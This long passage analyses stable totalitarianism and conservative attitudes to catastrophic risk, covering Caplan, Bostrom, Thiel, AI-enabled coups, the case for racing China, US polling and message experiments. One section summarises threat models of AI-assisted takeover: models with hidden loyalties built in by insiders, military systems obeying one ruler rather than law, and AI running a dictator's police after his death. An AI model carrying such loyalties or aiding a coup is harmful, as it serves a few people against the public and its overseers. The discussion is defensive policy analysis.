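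Researchers use "stable totalitarianism" to mean a totalitarian order that nothing inside or outside it can end. This risk is easier for a sceptic to take seriously than human extinction, because many people remember the Soviet Union, while nobody has seen a species-ending virus. Conservatives can also dislike the idea of permanent subjection without sharing Bostrom's hopes for a technologically transformed humanity.

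### Caplan's argument

Caplan's chapter, *The totalitarian threat*, begins with the twentieth century, when governments in Russia, Germany, China and elsewhere killed more than 100 million civilians. Caplan argues that these governments could have stayed in power with a small fraction of the violence. They used the rest to turn people with ordinary selfish concerns into willing servants.

None of the main regimes stayed totalitarian for long. Caplan notes, in extracts he posted on Econlib (2005), that Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted less than 13 years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to decay or whether the world was lucky. If they always decay, totalitarianism hardly belongs on a list of global catastrophic risks.

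Foreign armies destroyed the Nazi regime. In the Soviet Union and China, a new leader relaxed the system after the old one died, and Caplan thinks foreign influence contributed here too. Future leaders could see that people in freer countries lived better, which weakened their faith in their own system. A regime could try to keep its future leaders ignorant of life abroad, but it would then fall dangerously behind its rivals. So as long as free countries exist, a totalitarian state has to expose its future leaders to ideas that may undermine it.

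Two developments could remove this weakness. New technology might solve the succession problem, for example by keeping a dictator alive for centuries or by detecting disloyal heirs. Caplan told the 80,000 Hours podcast that if Stalin's life-extension programme had worked, there would be an 80% chance that he still ruled Russia. The next guest, Anders Sandberg of Oxford, disagreed. A world government would remove the weakness more completely, because there would be no foreign army to defeat it and no freer country to compare it with.

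Caplan expects the demand for world government to come from people trying to prevent catastrophes. He observes that fascists and communists both claimed that the world faced a grave danger which only great sacrifices could avert. Fear of climate change or engineered pandemics might likewise lead states to unite and watch their populations. He recommends protecting individual liberty, teaching people what totalitarian regimes did, and keeping nations from merging into larger unions, and he thinks history shows that "moderation and inaction are underrated".

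His 5% is the chance that a totalitarian world government emerges in the next thousand years and then lasts for at least a thousand more. The older 80,000 Hours profile reports this as a 5% risk of "perpetual" totalitarianism, which is a stronger claim than Caplan made, and judges the true risk to be much lower. A later profile, 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism*, puts it below 1% over roughly the next century. The two estimates are closer than they look. If Caplan's 5% is spread evenly over ten centuries, the risk per century is

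1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.5%

Both numbers are guesses, as their authors say, and the risk is unlikely to be spread evenly over time if the main danger comes from technologies that arrive in this century.

### Do successors really soften?

Caplan's account of succession fits history only roughly. The historian Joseph Torigian agrees that Khrushchev and Deng were more open to reform than their predecessors. But in *A Hard Act to Follow*, Torigian (2023) attributes their rise to prestige, manipulation and coercion rather than the appeal of their policies. If he is right, it was partly luck that the winners were reformers, and the next succession is less likely to bring reform than Caplan's account implies.

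North Korea is a harder case because the Kim family has ruled for more than 75 years and passed power on twice, despite bordering a rich and free country whose people speak the same language. One contributor to Econlib's book club commentary on *The theory and practice of oligarchical collectivism*, the forbidden book in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, suggests that a dynasty can choose heirs as brutal as the founder, whereas an ordinary dictator eliminates anyone ruthless enough to replace him. Another doubts that families select for brutality so well.

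A regime that has softened can also harden again. In the podcast interview *Minxin Pei Warns China Has Descended into Totalitarianism* (Democracy Paradox, 2026), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China is now closer to totalitarianism than to ordinary authoritarianism, though real political reform had seemed possible in the 1980s. These cases suggest Caplan is right that past regimes were short-lived partly by accident, but they don't show that any regime could last a thousand years.

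### How AI could help someone take and keep power

The later 80,000 Hours profile lists three forces that have brought down totalitarian regimes: competition from other states, resistance at home, and change when leaders die. Advanced AI might weaken all three. It could give one country an overwhelming military advantage and let the police monitor everyone at once. A dictator could also put an AI system in charge of the army and the police to pursue his goals after his death. Error correction, which keeps digital files intact when they are copied, might stop those goals from drifting. Even assuming the technology allowed this and a dictator tried it, 80,000 Hours puts his chance of success at only about 5%.

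Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) found in *AI-tocracy* that Chinese local authorities bought more facial-recognition technology after local unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. In Noahpinion's *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century*, the economics writer Noah Smith worries that digital technology is creating order in autocracies and chaos in democracies, though he says it is far too early to know whether this will continue. But phones and encrypted messages also help people organise against a government.

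Caplan's scenario requires a world government, but a coup requires only one country. Leaders who seize power illegally have always needed many people to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet special forces balked at storming the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed within days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that this protection would disappear if AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials. They describe three dangers:

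- A head of state could openly deploy military and government systems that obey him personally, and not the law.
- Someone at an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into a model that the army later adopts.
- A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a takeover or develop weapons.

Their remedies include rules against AI systems helping with a coup, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful systems among several institutions. No one has carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about future technology. But it lets advocates point to a threat of tyranny that calls for new safeguards, whereas the threat in Caplan's chapter calls mainly for restraint.

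### Hayek, *National Review* and Orwell

Fear of tyranny has a long history in conservative thought. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central economic planning leads towards dictatorship even if the planners mean well. A plan has to rank thousands of aims, he reasoned, and citizens agree on only a few of them. A parliament cannot settle so many disagreements, so it hands the decisions to officials, who need propaganda and force to make everyone comply. Decades later, in *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, Hayek warned that governments had always used emergencies as a pretext for eroding individual liberty. A conservative who accepts this warning will be wary of anyone who announces an emergency on the scale of human extinction.

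Hayek accepted some regulation, however. He thought a government could ban poisonous substances, or require precautions in their use, without threatening a free economy. He even favoured an international federation with the power to stop states from harming one another, provided it could not direct their economies. He also rejected the conservative label, in his essay "Why I Am Not a Conservative". Hayek and Caplan belong to the part of the right that distrusts the state in general. Conservatives who care most about national strength or religion may fear totalitarianism for quite different reasons.

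American anticommunists combined the two kinds of concern. When William F. Buckley founded the magazine *National Review* in 1955, its statement of beliefs ridiculed liberals' faith in world government, the United Nations and international control of atomic materials. Yet one of its first editors, James Burnham, had argued in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) that atomic weapons would probably lead to a single world power. Burnham wanted the United States to become that power before the Soviet Union did.

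The left also has a tradition of fearing tyranny. George Orwell was a democratic socialist when he wrote Nineteen Eighty-Four, his novel about totalitarianism. Reviewing Hayek in 1944, he agreed that state control of the economy could give a small minority terrible powers, but he thought that unregulated capitalism also produced tyranny. Today, civil liberties groups oppose police use of facial recognition, and many people on the left worry about the power of technology companies. The left and right may therefore differ more in whom they suspect of planning tyranny than in how much they fear it. The work on AI-enabled coups could interest both, because it treats presidents, generals and company executives as equally capable of attempting one.

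### The case for watching everyone

Bostrom has also made the best-known argument for the kind of safeguard that Caplan fears. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (helpful technologies) or grey (technologies with mixed effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if people could have built them from household materials instead of scarce uranium or plutonium.

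Some arithmetic shows why ordinary policing would not be enough. Suppose that a million people could each make and release a virus that kills billions, and that each has only a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does it that year is

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

To reduce this to 1% a year, the police would have to stop about 99 of every 100 attempts. They would need to know what almost everyone was doing before any crime took place, and in every country, since a virus released in one would spread to the rest.

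Bostrom therefore concludes that a world with such a technology would need extremely effective preventive policing. If the danger came from states, for example because each had a strong incentive to strike first, the world would also need a global authority able to restrain them. He thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that no black ball exists, though he does not claim to know that one does. He also acknowledges that the same surveillance could help a despot stay in power.

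Critics dispute whether surveillance is necessary even if such a virus exists. In a discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that very good vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems would also work. The participant also doubts that any familiar kind of government would use mass surveillance to stop the pandemic without doing more harm afterwards. Another replies that the critic exaggerates what Bostrom recommends.

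If good defences against engineered viruses prove possible and arrive in time, people can have safety without a police state. If they do not, someone who rules out surveillance on principle is accepting a high chance of disaster. 80,000 Hours considers both totalitarianism and such a disaster serious dangers, and says it does not know how to weigh them against each other.

### Thiel's warning about a world state

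Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, thinks people have weighed the risks of catastrophe and totalitarianism badly. In a June 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, a conservative columnist at the *New York Times*, he put this in Christian terms, saying that the Antichrist would take power by talking constantly about Armageddon and promising to prevent it.

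The argument also works without the theology. People are afraid of nuclear war, runaway AI and climate change. A dangerous technology that one country bans can still come from another, so the obvious remedy is an authority that can enforce a ban everywhere. That authority could also suppress its opponents everywhere, leaving them nowhere to flee. Thiel objects that people who worry about these catastrophes seldom worry as much about the government needed to prevent them. He does not deny that the catastrophes are possible.

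Caplan had made much the same argument in 2008, when he described a particularly scary scenario in which "overblown doomsday worries become the rationale for world government". *Cosmopolitan case against world government*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, adds that a world government is probably not needed to solve the world's main problems and might make some of them worse. It also concedes that people who warn against world government risk looking like paranoid conspiracy theorists.

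These warnings are strongest against proposals for a single authority with its own means of enforcement. They are weaker against more modest measures, since states have cooperated on aviation safety and smallpox for decades without forming a world government. Douthat also pointed out that a would-be world ruler might find Palantir's products very useful, yet Thiel fears such tools less than he fears a world state.

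Thiel's position is awkward for people trying to reduce catastrophic risk. Evidence of danger might persuade someone who thinks AI is harmless, but Thiel already takes the danger seriously, and more talk of it would increase his fear of what governments will do in response.

### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

Thiel accepts that there is a problem but rejects a remedy, while other people reject both. In *Solution Aversion*, Campbell and Kay (2014) tested whether people become more sceptical about a problem when they dislike the policies proposed to solve it.

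Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Republicans and Democrats read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the twenty-first century. Some participants then evaluated a policy based on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, while others evaluated one based on the free market, such as innovative green technology. Among Republicans, 22% of the regulation group believed that temperatures would rise by at least 3.2 degrees, compared with 55% of the free-market group. The proposed policy made no difference to Democrats' beliefs about the rise.

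A column about the study, the Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), gives the figures as 17% and 64%. Both accounts show an effect in the same direction, but its exact size would be unreliable even if the figures matched, because each experiment had only 120 to 188 participants. If about 30 Republicans saw each version, the 33-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about ±23 points.

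The effect extended beyond climate change and beyond Republicans. In a study of Republicans, those with strong free-market beliefs were especially likely to accept the American Lung Association's warnings about air pollution when the proposed policies suited those beliefs. In another experiment, participants read about violent home break-ins, and those who favoured gun control were more likely to play down the problem when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

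Solution aversion may explain Baum's remark. Conservatives tend to dislike the remedies proposed for many catastrophic risks, such as a tax, a regulator or a treaty, but they already favour remedies for totalitarianism such as limits on government and a strong defence against dictators. This may be partly why some conservatives find the risk believable. If so, their interest should fall when they hear that preventing totalitarianism requires a new UN agency. Researchers could test this by changing the remedy while keeping the description of the risk the same.

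The explanation remains a conjecture. Campbell and Kay measured what people believed shortly after reading about a policy, not whether they later supported it. They also chose subjects that had divided Americans for years. Many people have no settled view on whether AI might help a dictator, so a proposed remedy could have a larger or smaller effect on them.

If solution aversion applies, an advocate who begins with totalitarianism and moves on to other risks may gain little. A listener can agree that governments must not use AI to watch everyone but still reject the claim that AI could escape human control, because that claim seems to call for a powerful regulator.

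### Racing against a totalitarian rival

Fear of tyranny can also lead people to want AI sooner. If the first country to build superintelligence could dominate the world, someone who fears a Chinese victory may see every domestic safety rule as help for Beijing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of China. He thought a comfortable lead would also help with safety, because the leader could slow down at the most dangerous moment, which a close race would not allow. Burnham had reasoned similarly about the atomic bomb. American lawmakers who discuss AI often turn first to competition with China.

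The choice depends on a comparison. If permanent tyranny and permanent loss of control are equally bad, racing makes sense when

fall in the chance of lasting tyranny > rise in the chance of losing control

Suppose, using invented numbers, that racing reduces the chance that a totalitarian rival gets superintelligence first from 30% to 10%, but raises the chance that people lose control of AI from 5% to 10%. If every victory for the rival led to permanent world tyranny, racing would reduce the risk of tyranny by 20 points and add only 5 points of risk from loss of control, so it would be the better choice. But if only one such victory in 20 led to permanent tyranny, in line with 80,000 Hours' guess about would-be eternal dictators, racing would reduce that risk by only one point and would be a mistake. With these numbers, racing is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the rival's victories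 would lead to permanent tyranny.

The comparison leaves out shorter tyrannies, which have killed millions of people. Including them would strengthen the case for racing. The comparison also leaves out China's response. If China speeds up because the United States does, the American lead may not grow, while both countries take more risks.

Racing can also risk tyranny at home. A government that put winning above everything else might give a few officials control of the most powerful AI systems and keep their work secret. Bostrom's warning about a small group controlling the first superintelligence applies equally to a group of Americans. Conservatives in Hayek's tradition have reason to worry about such a project, even if its purpose is to defeat a dictatorship.

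### How one listener might judge four measures

Imagine an American voter who doubts that AI will ever escape human control but worries a great deal about tyranny. An advocate convinces the voter that stable totalitarianism is a risk, then proposes four measures. The voter's answers below are inferences from that worry, not survey results.

| Measure | Whose power it limits | Whose power it could increase | Likely answer |
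|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on government use of AI | Police, army and president | Courts and Congress | Yes |
| Transparency rules for AI companies | Company executives | Regulators | Yes, if the rules are narrow |
| Controls on exports of advanced chips | A rival state | The voter's own government | Depends on which government the voter fears more |
| An international inspection body | Every state and company it inspects | International officials | Probably no |

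The first measure suits the voter best. Congress could require a warrant before the police use AI to search through private data, or forbid military systems that obey one person regardless of the law. The voter would mainly worry that such limits might weaken the army against a foreign dictator. But these limits would do little about an engineered pandemic or an AI system that nobody can shut down, so an advocate who cares mainly about those risks would have won the voter's support on a different issue.

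Transparency rules could require a company to publish its safety tests and to say who can change a model's instructions. This would make it harder to hide a model's loyalty to a few people or to keep a dangerous capability for insiders. A conservative voter will want to know what officials can do with the information. A duty to publish gives officials little new power, unlike a licence that an agency can withdraw for vague reasons. Hayek accepted laws on handling poisons, and his readers could accept a publishing rule on the same grounds.

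Export controls on advanced chips may limit a totalitarian government's surveillance and weapons, but enforcing them lets officials at home decide who may trade with whom, and perhaps track where chips go after a sale. A voter worried mostly about the Chinese government will probably accept this, but a libertarian more concerned about federal power may not. The controls also do nothing to slow AI development at home, so they can serve people who simply want to win the AI race as well as those who want time for safety work.

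The inspection body might do the most to counter a secret project to build superintelligence in a dictatorship, if the dictatorship let the inspectors in, but it is also the measure that most resembles the beginnings of a world government. An advocate who opens by warning of permanent world tyranny may make the voter even more suspicious of the inspection body, which could reduce support for it.

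Conservative support for action could depend on how the international body is designed. A permanent agency that can punish states is close to what Caplan and Thiel fear. Countries could instead inspect one another under an agreement with fixed rules and an end date. Reagan, a lifelong anticommunist, agreed to something like this in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American and Soviet inspectors could visit each other's missile sites for 13 years, and neither country answered to a world authority. Some conservatives accused Reagan of trusting Moscow too much, but the Senate approved the treaty 93 to 5.

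## How far do left and right differ, and do tailored messages work?

In the summer of 2025, American Democrats and Republicans were about equally worried about AI. By the autumn of 2026, Democrats were considerably more worried than Republicans, although most people in both parties still wanted the government to keep AI under human control. The size of the difference depends heavily on the question, because someone can tell a pollster they are concerned about AI, never think about it otherwise, and still have firm views on a particular law.

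### Concern when a pollster asks

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June 2025 for *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025). It found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, rather than more excited than concerned or equally both. Republicans had been the more worried party since 2021, but the share of Republicans who were more concerned had fallen by nine points since 2023, while the Democratic share had risen from 31% in 2021.

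In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) still found almost no difference between left and right in how many people saw AI as a risk to society. In September, an AP-NORC poll described by Labow (2026) in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found a 22-point gap over the speed of AI development, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported a 24-point gap over whether the risks were "very serious".

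| Poll | Date | Answer counted | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% |
| University of Wisconsin–Madison | July 2026 | AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% |
| YouGov | 18–21 September 2026 | The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| Labow (AP-NORC) | 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% |

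Part of the change between July and September may come from the wording. The Wisconsin figure combines people who see AI as somewhat risky with those who see it as very risky, so two parties can match even if one is much more alarmed. The YouGov figure includes only the most alarmed.

Events probably contributed too. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) note in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, their report on the AP-NORC poll, that by late September the heads of leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown and President Trump was arguing against one because of China.

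The best evidence that liberals and conservatives have moved apart on AI comes from a question about extinction. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might "cause the end of the human race". About 46% were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, going from 45% to 44%. Whatever Republican leaders have said about AI, conservatives remain about as worried about extinction as they were in 2023.

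Polls that ask about the risk of human extinction from AI in different ways get very different results. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans in September 2026 were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Goddard's *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026) reports a Politico poll from the same month in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But in a poll that spring, only 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct. People who think extinction very improbable can still be "very concerned" about it because it would be so bad. So an advocate who tells a legislator that three-quarters of voters fear extinction is quoting a real figure, but it doesn't show that those voters think extinction is likely.

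### Few voters rank AI among their top issues

The 27% comes from a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The survey also measured salience, which is how prominent an issue is in people's minds without prompting. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that only 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters surveyed thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two.

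About 2% of voters both expected AI to cause human extinction and made AI a priority, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Among everyone else, the share who made AI a priority was about one in 18. Both fractions are rough because of rounding, but expecting extinction seems to have had hardly any effect on whether a voter treated AI as an important political issue.

Jain's title suggests that these voters do not care. They may also doubt that voting would help, or may have picked "likely" without much thought. Either way, a politician who ignores the subject has had little to fear from them. The subject's salience has been rising quickly, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, but it started so low that most pollsters' lists of issues did not include AI.

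### Support for particular laws

Support for AI safety rules is high and fairly even across parties. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. The party divide on this question cannot be very large, because even if Republicans made up 30% of the sample and every opponent were a Republican, only 30% of Republicans would be opposed. In the spring of 2025, Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed progress.

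Agreement weakens when a poll question mentions a rival country. Respondents to the Politico poll were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries, and Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. Republicans were more likely to give high priority to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, and Democrats to limiting environmental harm. A Republican can want both human control and a lead over China, and respondents to many surveys never have to choose between them.

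The parties also differ over whom they trust to regulate AI. In a March 2025 Pew survey of 3,605 adults, 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to do so effectively and 33% trusted the European Union, compared with 36% and 54% of Democrats. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats were again more doubtful about the American government in February 2026. Democrats may therefore want strict rules without wanting the Trump administration to write them. Trump was president during both surveys, and the pattern could well reverse under a Democratic president.

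These findings may not hold elsewhere. In Britain, people with right-wing views tend to see more benefit in a range of AI applications, according to Perez and Dutta (2025).

### How the parties split over climate change

Some catastrophic risks divide Americans far more than AI does. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adults to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction.

| Cause | Democrats | Republicans |
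|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 56% | 55% |
| Climate change | 56% | 12% |
| A pandemic | 35% | 19% |
| An asteroid | 19% | 25% |
| AI or robots | 12% | 18% |
| A religious apocalypse | 5% | 19% |

The survey reached about 400 Democrats and 290 Republicans, so the six-point difference on AI is within the margin of error, while the differences on climate change and pandemics are well outside it. In a 2025 poll, EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* also found a smaller partisan gap for AI, at 13 points, than for any other industry it covered, though Democrats were more worried than Republicans about the environmental impact of every one.

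Democrats and Republicans were once much closer on climate change. The sociologists Aaron McCright and Riley Dunlap traced the split through Gallup's yearly polls. In 2001, about 60% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans said that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2010, the figures were 70% and 29%. The gap had grown from 11 points to 41, while the scientific evidence had grown stronger.

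Political scientists attribute much of this to cues from party leaders. Few voters read climate research. They hear politicians talk about it, and infer what people like them believe from the politicians they trust and those they dislike. Jon Krosnick and colleagues documented an early case by polling Americans before and after the Clinton administration's campaign for the Kyoto climate treaty in late 1997. Overall opinion hardly changed, but Democrats and Republicans moved further apart, mainly because more Democrats adopted the president's view.

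Support from one party's politicians can turn the other party's voters against a position. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula found that news coverage of climate change featured Democratic politicians more often than Republican ones, and that Republican voters became more sceptical after Democratic messages became prominent. On this account, Al Gore led many Republicans to see climate change as a Democratic cause before their own leaders had settled on a position. In 2008, the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, still had a plan to cap carbon emissions. Republican leaders turned against such plans soon afterwards, and their voters then heard from both parties that climate change was a Democratic cause.

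Cues are only part of the explanation. Fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks also promoted doubt, and solution aversion would have made a carbon tax hard for many Republicans to accept no matter who proposed it. Politicians follow their voters as well as lead them, so the effect of cues alone is hard to measure.

So far, the public doesn't clearly associate AI with either party. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters trusted their own party more. The parties could still give their voters a clear cue on AI, and the rise in concern among liberals alone could be the start of that process.

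### What members of Congress have said

Members of Congress are the likeliest source of such cues. For *What Washington Says About AGI*, published on the forum LessWrong, the author spent a few hundred dollars on having language models study the public statements of every sitting member. The work had three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for what each member had said about AI and collected quotations.
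2. GPT-4o scored each member from 0 to 100 on three things: how seriously they took artificial general intelligence, how concerned they were about existential risk, and how far competition with China dominated their views.
3. The author plotted the scores against ratings of each member's ideology from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress.

Few members took artificial general intelligence seriously, and those who did were spread across the ideological range. Most of the members with the highest scores for existential risk were Democrats, but the other members' scores showed no clear pattern. Both parties talked about China often, but the most conservative members were more likely to talk only about China.

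The author lists 21 members who take advanced AI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. The pattern is clearer in this list than in the plots. The following count is based on the author's short description of each member.

| Main concern | Democrats and Sanders | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, at least to some degree | 10 | 4 |
| Mostly or only losing a race with China | 1 | 6 |

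The Republicans in the first row are Josh Hawley, Mike Rounds, Dan Crenshaw and Nathaniel Moran, though the author is unsure about Crenshaw. The only Democrat in the second row is Elissa Slotkin of Michigan. A party difference based on 21 people could owe a lot to individual biographies. Three of the members strongest on safety have technical training, and all three happen to be Democrats: Bill Foster is a physicist who used neural networks in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a degree in computer science, and Don Beyer was taking a master's in machine learning at 75.

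The method has other weaknesses. The model found no substantial quotations for 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and the author left them off the plots. AI is probably not a priority for most of them, but we can't infer from their silence what they would think after a briefing. Language models are also unreliable at giving scores on a scale. The author reduced this problem by averaging over the scores that GPT-4o rated as likely. The author also spot-checked the results and found at least one small error in the quotations.

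The definition of existential concern matters more. The author told GPT-4o to give high scores to politicians who see AI as a risk to humanity, "not just the US". This separates fear of extinction from fear of China, as intended. But a conservative who worries about AI and speaks of the danger to America could get a low score because of his wording, so some of the party difference may come from how members talk.

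A commenter who works in politics added that a member of Congress can express concern about AI and then oppose every bill on it, since any bill has some flaw to point to. The later count, described above, of 40 members who had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control also measures statements rather than votes. It used a lower bar too, since members can discuss a subject without taking it seriously, so the two counts do not show that support in Congress doubled.

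### Moral reframing

If people begin to associate concern about a risk with one party, advocates can try to persuade the other party through moral reframing, which means arguing for a position by appealing to values the audience already holds. The idea draws on research by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and others, who found that liberals base their moral judgements mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives also give weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

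Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this in *The Moral Roots of Environmental Attitudes* (2013). They first examined newspaper columns and public service advertisements and found that environmental arguments mostly concerned harm and care. They then randomly assigned 308 people to read one of three texts. One described the damage humans do to nature and called protecting it a moral duty. Another described a contaminated planet that people needed to clean up, with photographs of filthy water and a forest full of rubbish. The third was about the history of neckties.

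Conservatives who read about contamination felt more disgust and expressed more support for protecting the environment. The text largely eliminated the difference between liberals and conservatives.

In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer extended the finding to other issues and to liberals. Conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were "proud and patriotic Americans" than after reading about equal rights. Liberals supported military spending more when the argument was that the army gives poor people a reliable salary and equal standing. But when Feinberg and Willer asked participants to persuade the other side, fewer than one in ten appealed to that side's values unprompted.

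Closing the environmental gap is a very large effect, and the experiment was too small to measure it well. If half of the 308 participants were conservatives, about 50 of them read each text. With groups of that size, a study can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.55 standard deviations, roughly seven times what Kalla and Broockman's canvassers achieved in an 11-minute conversation. Effects found in small studies also tend to be overestimates.

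Larger studies of related techniques have been less encouraging. In 2016 Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested arguments for climate policy on 1,675 people, citing its benefits for jobs and innovation, for health or for community life. None of these arguments worked better than the usual one about climate risk. The study tested practical benefits rather than moral values, so it bears more directly on Baum's advice about co-benefits. Co-benefits may be less persuasive to voters than to officials with budgets.

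A trial by Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action, including an appeal to loyalty, authority and purity, among more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. At best, they raised belief in climate change and support for climate policy by between 2% and 3%, mostly among people who were not sceptics to begin with. None led people to do more of a tedious task that paid for planting trees.

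Moral reframing probably helps a little, though it affects survey answers more than behavior. It could work better on AI than on climate change, because fewer people have taken sides on AI. The messenger also matters, and the climate research suggests that a patriotic argument may put people off the cause if it comes from a politician they dislike.

### Experiments on AI messages

Some campaigners want to change a message's topic instead of the values it appeals to. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that the public struggles to engage with extinction because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and lose interest in dangers unlike anything in their own lives. Losing a job or seeing a child grow attached to a chatbot is much easier to imagine.

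A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. It included three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling.

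Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though they came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons appealed mainly to the oldest respondents and to Trump voters, which is the study's clearest sign that conservatives might respond to a different argument from other people.

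This kind of test can rank messages well, but it cannot show that any of them works. Participants always have to pick a least compelling message, so one theme must come last even if all six would persuade people. The test had no control group that read no message, and it did not give participants the chance to sign a real petition after reading one. Each theme's score also depended on only three sentences. One odd message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a badly written line about extinction could have done the same for that theme.

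The focus groups also complicate the advice to talk about jobs. Participants cared a lot about their work, but they saw retraining as their own responsibility and seldom connected the threat to their jobs with politics.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect that public anger about more immediate harms will push AI up the political agenda and create demand for laws that also reduce the extreme risks. Politicians could instead address only the harms the public is angry about. The essay on political will reports that child safety was the main AI risk on the agenda at the most recent G7 summit. The ministers' declaration mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control. A rule keeping children away from companion chatbots would not help if a laboratory were losing control of its most powerful model. Relying on anger about immediate harms makes most sense for measures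 that also address the extreme risks, such as independent testing or a duty to report incidents.

Other critics have the opposite worry, that talk of extinction draws attention away from discrimination, false information and other harms that AI already does. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, then said how concerned they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks without making them less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants were much more concerned about present harms than about catastrophic risks.

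These experiments assigned people to groups at random, so they are better evidence of an effect than the ranking of messages. The two studies are compatible. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people consider nearer harms more pressing, but messages about extinction still raise concern about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi measured individual opinion shortly after people read a few headlines. Their result does not rule out that the issues compete for legislators' time, because a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a parliamentary committee can hold two inquiries.

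ControlAI opened its briefings with the risk of extinction and won over many British parliamentarians. A legislator in a 45-minute meeting can ask questions and see who has signed the statement on the table, while a survey respondent has a few seconds to read one sentence. Extinction might therefore be a good theme for a meeting even if it is the worst one for a petition.

### More than one conservative audience

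All of these studies sort people by party or on a left-right scale, which groups very different conservatives together. The president of an effective altruism group at BYU-Idaho has described its 21 student members, nearly all of them conservative. BYU-Idaho is a religious university, ranked by some lists as the most conservative in America, and about 98% of its students belong to the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints. The group's members see effective altruism as a way to obey the commandment to love one's neighbour, and they are most interested in global health and poverty. Because of their religious convictions, they typically give little weight to risks that could wipe out most of humanity, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

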